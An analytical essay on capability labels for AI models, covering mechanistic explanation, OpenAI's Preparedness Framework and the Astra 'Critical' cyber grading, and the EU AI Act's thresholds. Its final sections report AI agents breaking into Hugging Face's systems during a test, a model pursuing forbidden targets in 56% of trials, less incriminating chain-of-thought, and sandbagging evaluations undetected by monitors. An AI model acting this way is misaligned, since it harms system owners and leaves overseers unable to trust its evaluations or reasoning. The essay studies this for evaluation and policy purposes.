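Most people accept that nerve cells and beliefs can both explain why someone opened an umbrella. A critic who thinks matrix multiplication rules out reasoning must either say the same about nerve cells or explain why machines are different. Predicting text does not rule out reasoning either. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model may have to draw the conclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues add that matrix multiplication is compatible with every possible answer, right or wrong, so knowing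 that a model uses it doesn't help us predict which answer the model will give. Describing a model as multiplying matrices assumes less than saying it can reason, but is also much less informative.

Their argument is convincing against such general descriptions, but traced mechanisms are more specific, and some of them do compete with labels:

| Mechanism | Label | Do they compete? |
|---|---|---|
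| Matrix multiplication | Can add | No |
| A rough path and a last-digit path | Can add | No, the paths explain how it adds |
| A rough path and a last-digit path | Adds by carrying | Yes |
| Stored answers to the 500 benchmark sums | Can add three-digit numbers | Yes |

In the last case the mechanism is also the better explanation, because it lets us correctly predict that the model will fail on new sums. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can happen. They note that people who predict failure on slightly altered problems rely on the specific hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns, not on the fact that it was trained to predict text. A label therefore adds nothing to the explanation when the mechanism accounts for the successes and shows that they won't extend as far as the label implies. A mechanism that explains success across the label's whole range instead supports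 the label by filling in what it left out, as chromosomes did for "gene".

### What a realist would need to find

Realists about "reasoning" could accept an arrangement of parts rather than a single component, even one that differs between models, as long as it produces the scores. To show that such an arrangement exists, researchers could identify it using only syllogisms, then weaken it and test whether scores also fall on planning problems and number sequences with different answer formats. Scores on grammar and simple recall should stay the same, and random changes of equal size should lower scores much less. Strengthening the arrangement, or transplanting it as Quirke and colleagues did with addition, should raise scores on the same range of tasks.

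Even that would show only that each model needs the arrangement to reason. Borsboom's standard requires differences in reasoning to cause the differences in scores, so researchers would also have to compare many models and find that those in which the arrangement works better solve more problems for that reason. Gurnee and colleagues ran their main tests on a few models from one company, and their figures of 54% and 70% measure how often a swap succeeded, not how well each model reasons.

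If each kind of reasoning problem depended on its own parts of the model, and researchers could damage those parts without affecting performance on the other kinds, that would be strong evidence against the view that "reasoning" names a capability. A narrower label might still name one. For example, "can use an intermediate step without writing it down" fits the ablation results better than "reasoning" does.

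## How developers and lawmakers define and use capability labels

Companies and governments have to decide what to do about a model long before anyone has traced the mechanism behind its "reasoning" or its skill at hacking. Several have written their own definitions of capability labels to guide these decisions. Most of these definitions describe what a model could do, how it compares with other models, or how much computing power went into it, and leave open how it works internally.

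### OpenAI's High and Critical grades

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles capabilities that could lead to severe harm, by which it means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two grades of capability in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The cybersecurity grades refer to exploits, which use a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't allow, and to "hardened" systems, which their owners have specially protected.

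| Grade | One way to reach it | Another way to reach it | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Have safeguards before release and before large-scale use inside the company |
| Critical | With tools but no human help, find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

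These definitions fit the dispositional reading because they describe what a model could do with suitable tools, without specifying how. OpenAI's testing also fits this reading, since the company tests a model at its strongest settings, with the best available harness, in a version that almost never refuses. This serves the same purpose as Harding and Sharadin's advice to discard outputs that weren't attempts. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to elicit the capability.

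The definitions don't require the two ways of reaching a grade to have a common source. In this respect "Critical" is like "poisonous", a warning that both cyanide and arsenic need even though they harm the body in different ways.

Some of OpenAI's other thresholds depend partly on things outside the model. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help towards making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The laboratory trial with 153 novices showed that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much a model helps them. A model is High in self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, so the grade depends on how those researchers work. To be Critical in biology and chemistry, a model must help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat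 from start to finish without human help. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds similarly distinguish known weapons from novel ones.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The chief executive or a deputy makes the final decisions about safeguards and release. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

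No particular test score gives a model a grade under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that the framework contains hardly anything about the tests. A fixed pass mark would make the grades easier for outsiders to check, but it would be unsafe if a test was faulty or a model had already seen the answers. OpenAI soon had reason to worry about the second problem.

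### How Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had a few days of test results and some expert assessments. As a precaution, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had not yet found that the model was Critical, but the framework allows it to start on safeguards early.

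OpenAI published the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the material might have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

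Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra was over the threshold.

| The first definition of Critical requires | Evidence in OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|
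| Finding unknown flaws and building working exploits | Astra did this in V8, a browser and an operating system |
| All severity levels | The 20 flaws in the new test were of high severity |
| Many hardened critical systems | One hardened browser and one hardened operating system, besides V8 |
| No human intervention | Experts led the assessments, and the announcement doesn't describe what they contributed |

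The evidence in the first row is strong. A model can't take over a hardened browser by luck, and the test closely resembles the feared harm, so it requires much less extrapolation than inferring "reasoning" from a puzzle score. Generalising from two or three systems to "many" took judgement. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the grade is also looser than the definition. It omits the severity levels and changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed an expert's hint every few hours would meet the summary but not the definition.

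These results came from a version of Astra with the access that OpenAI gives to approved security defenders, so they don't describe what an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI graded the model's capability as Critical but judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and released it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the Critical grade as a finding that Astra was a "critical" cybersecurity *risk*, which could leave readers unsure why OpenAI was about to sell it.

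OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. But OpenAI was still using the definition from the April 2025 version in late October, when it graded a second, much cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra keeps the protections built for Astra, but OpenAI recommends Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol for the hardest coding tasks. Two models graded Critical can therefore differ a great deal.

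### High-impact capabilities and "model IQ"

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Evidence of these capabilities should come from suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. But the Act also presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

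A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives

6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

or nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion fragments, comes to 0.63 × 10<sup>25</sup> and stays below it. Neither figure depends on how the model answers a single question.

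A developer whose model passes the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

On the realist reading, a model can't lose a capability unless something in the model changes. Under the Act's definition, a model could lose its high-impact capabilities without changing, because a competitor released a better model. The definition may still suit a regulator that wants to monitor whichever models are most advanced.

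In late 2026, OpenAI proposed another general measure, perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to set the thresholds.

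Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gave the next three fragments of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Developers can't lower the figure by choosing easier questions, but they would have to agree on the text and allow for differences in how their models split it. "IQ" suggests much more than skill at predicting text. Two models with equal perplexity might also differ greatly at hacking if only one had further training in it. OpenAI seems to accept that one number isn't enough, because it wants the first threshold to prioritise how well people can monitor a model.

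### Benchmark questions and the EU's categories

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists what developers should consider when they assess systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code's three-part scheme. Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances come from the setting in which people use it. The paper describes capabilities as independent of context. This is hard to reconcile with Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games in different harnesses, unless one treats the harness as a condition for showing the capability, as Harding and Sharadin do.

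Prandi and colleagues studied how many questions in well-known benchmarks relate to the code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities. They chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each question to the categories it tested, if any. A question could belong to several categories.

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
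| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The last three capabilities are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The wider "loss of control" group had 844 questions, but 813 of them concerned misalignment with human intent, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

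The large question counts are less informative than they look. MMLU, a set of exam questions, supplied 115,700 of the 194,955 questions. The published files match that figure only if the count includes 99,842 extra training questions as well as the 14,042 in the actual test, so about half of all the questions seem to come from a part of MMLU that developers don't report scores on. Most of the "hallucination" questions are also from MMLU, and are classed that way because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues point out that this confuses not knowing something with making it up.

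The researchers checked Gemini against human experts on 597 questions and found substantial agreement. That check can't show whether Gemini recognises very rare categories. If 20 questions in the whole collection had tested self-replication, a random sample of 597 would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them. But such questions would be surprising in these benchmarks, which mostly test general knowledge, common sense and social bias.

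The choice of benchmarks matters more, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as specialised and confidential evaluations. Public tests of some of the missing capabilities already existed, such as METR's RE-Bench for AI research and the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench for self-replication. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) therefore overstates the result as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". The study supports the narrower conclusion that high scores on these six benchmarks give a developer no grounds for saying that its model can't replicate itself or evade oversight.

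### Reports, forecasts, triggers and explanations

People use capability labels for several purposes, and evidence that is good enough for one may be too weak for another. These examples concern cybersecurity:

| Use | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting results | Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench | An accurate record |
| Forecasting harm | Astra could break into many protected systems | Success that carries over to systems nobody tested |
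| Triggering safeguards | OpenAI must protect a Critical model during development | A forecast good enough for the decision |
| Explaining conduct | The model attacked a server because it is so good at hacking | Evidence that the ability made the difference |

Writers often move from reporting what a model did to forecasting what it will do. Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, studied how four AI companies advertise their models. OpenAI's page for GPT-5 showed scores on school mathematics and graduate-level science near suggested uses such as "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk". Zhang and colleagues cite Philip Agre's remark that AI vocabulary is elastic. "Planning", for example, can refer to a specific algorithm or to anything that one could plausibly call planning. They make the political argument that such advertising treats parts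 of human life as separate skills with a market price, whether or not its claims are true.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. This is a little weaker than the requirement described in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), which says that the Act requires benchmarking of all three. The paper also argues that benchmarks turn a limited technical result into public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety".

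Capability labels need the most care when they are used to explain conduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduces the company's internal safeguards with the words "Given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". The capabilities are given as the reason for OpenAI's safeguards, and a forecast of what Astra could do is enough to justify those. It is much harder to show that a capability explains what the model itself does.

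In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their hacking ability explains how they got in, but not why they tried. OpenAI later simulated the test with tempting targets that the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI grades High, pursued them in 56% of trials. Astra, which has the higher grade of Critical, never did. If hacking ability alone explained such attempts, Astra should have made more of them.

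The result supports the EU code's decision to list capabilities and propensities separately, but it doesn't show that Astra is safe in general. OpenAI has since added to the system card that a lack of failures in these tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may detect that it is being tested.

The system card describes Astra as "more capable of controlling its own CoT" (chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers) than Sol, and "less likely to include incriminating information" in it. If OpenAI had measured control separately, for instance by telling the model how to write its reasoning, the first statement could explain the second without circularity. That explanation could still be wrong, because OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, and a model that behaves better has less to incriminate it. Testers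 could check this by comparing the two models on tasks in which both had clearly misbehaved.

### Whether a threshold needs an explanation

One can argue that a threshold for action needs only a prediction. Police officers enforce a drink-driving limit without knowing how alcohol has affected a particular driver's brain. If safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*, a company that weighs only expected costs should adopt them when

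*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that a severe cyberattack would cost $200 billion and that delaying a model would cost $1 billion. With these invented figures, a company should delay the model if the attack is more than 0.5% likely, so it would make the same decision at 2% as at 90%. OpenAI therefore had good reason to act in August, even though it could say only that it couldn't rule out Critical capability.

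A company can also take precautions without first grading a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company should train its frontier models without live internet access, because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.

*p* is hard to estimate. By definition, a Critical capability creates a threat with no ready precedent, so there is no record of past attacks to show how often such a model leads to disaster. No one can test a model by letting it attack a working power station, either. Someone has to infer from a model's success against a browser how it would do against a power station, and that inference depends on why the model succeeded.

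Astra might do well on V8 because its source code and many past exploits are public, in which case we should expect Astra to do less well against an industrial controller whose code is secret. If it does well because it can work out how an unfamiliar program behaves, the controller is in more danger. The 20 V8 flaws are consistent with both explanations. Testers could distinguish between them by trying Astra on programs that have no published code or history of attacks. They would then learn under what conditions Astra succeeds, which may be enough for a regulator even if nobody finds the mechanism.

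Explanation matters even more when a company wants to conclude that a model is *not* dangerous. One working exploit shows that a model can build it, but a failure may come from a poor harness or a model that isn't trying. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors detecting this. The framework addresses such sandbagging by testing in a way that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.
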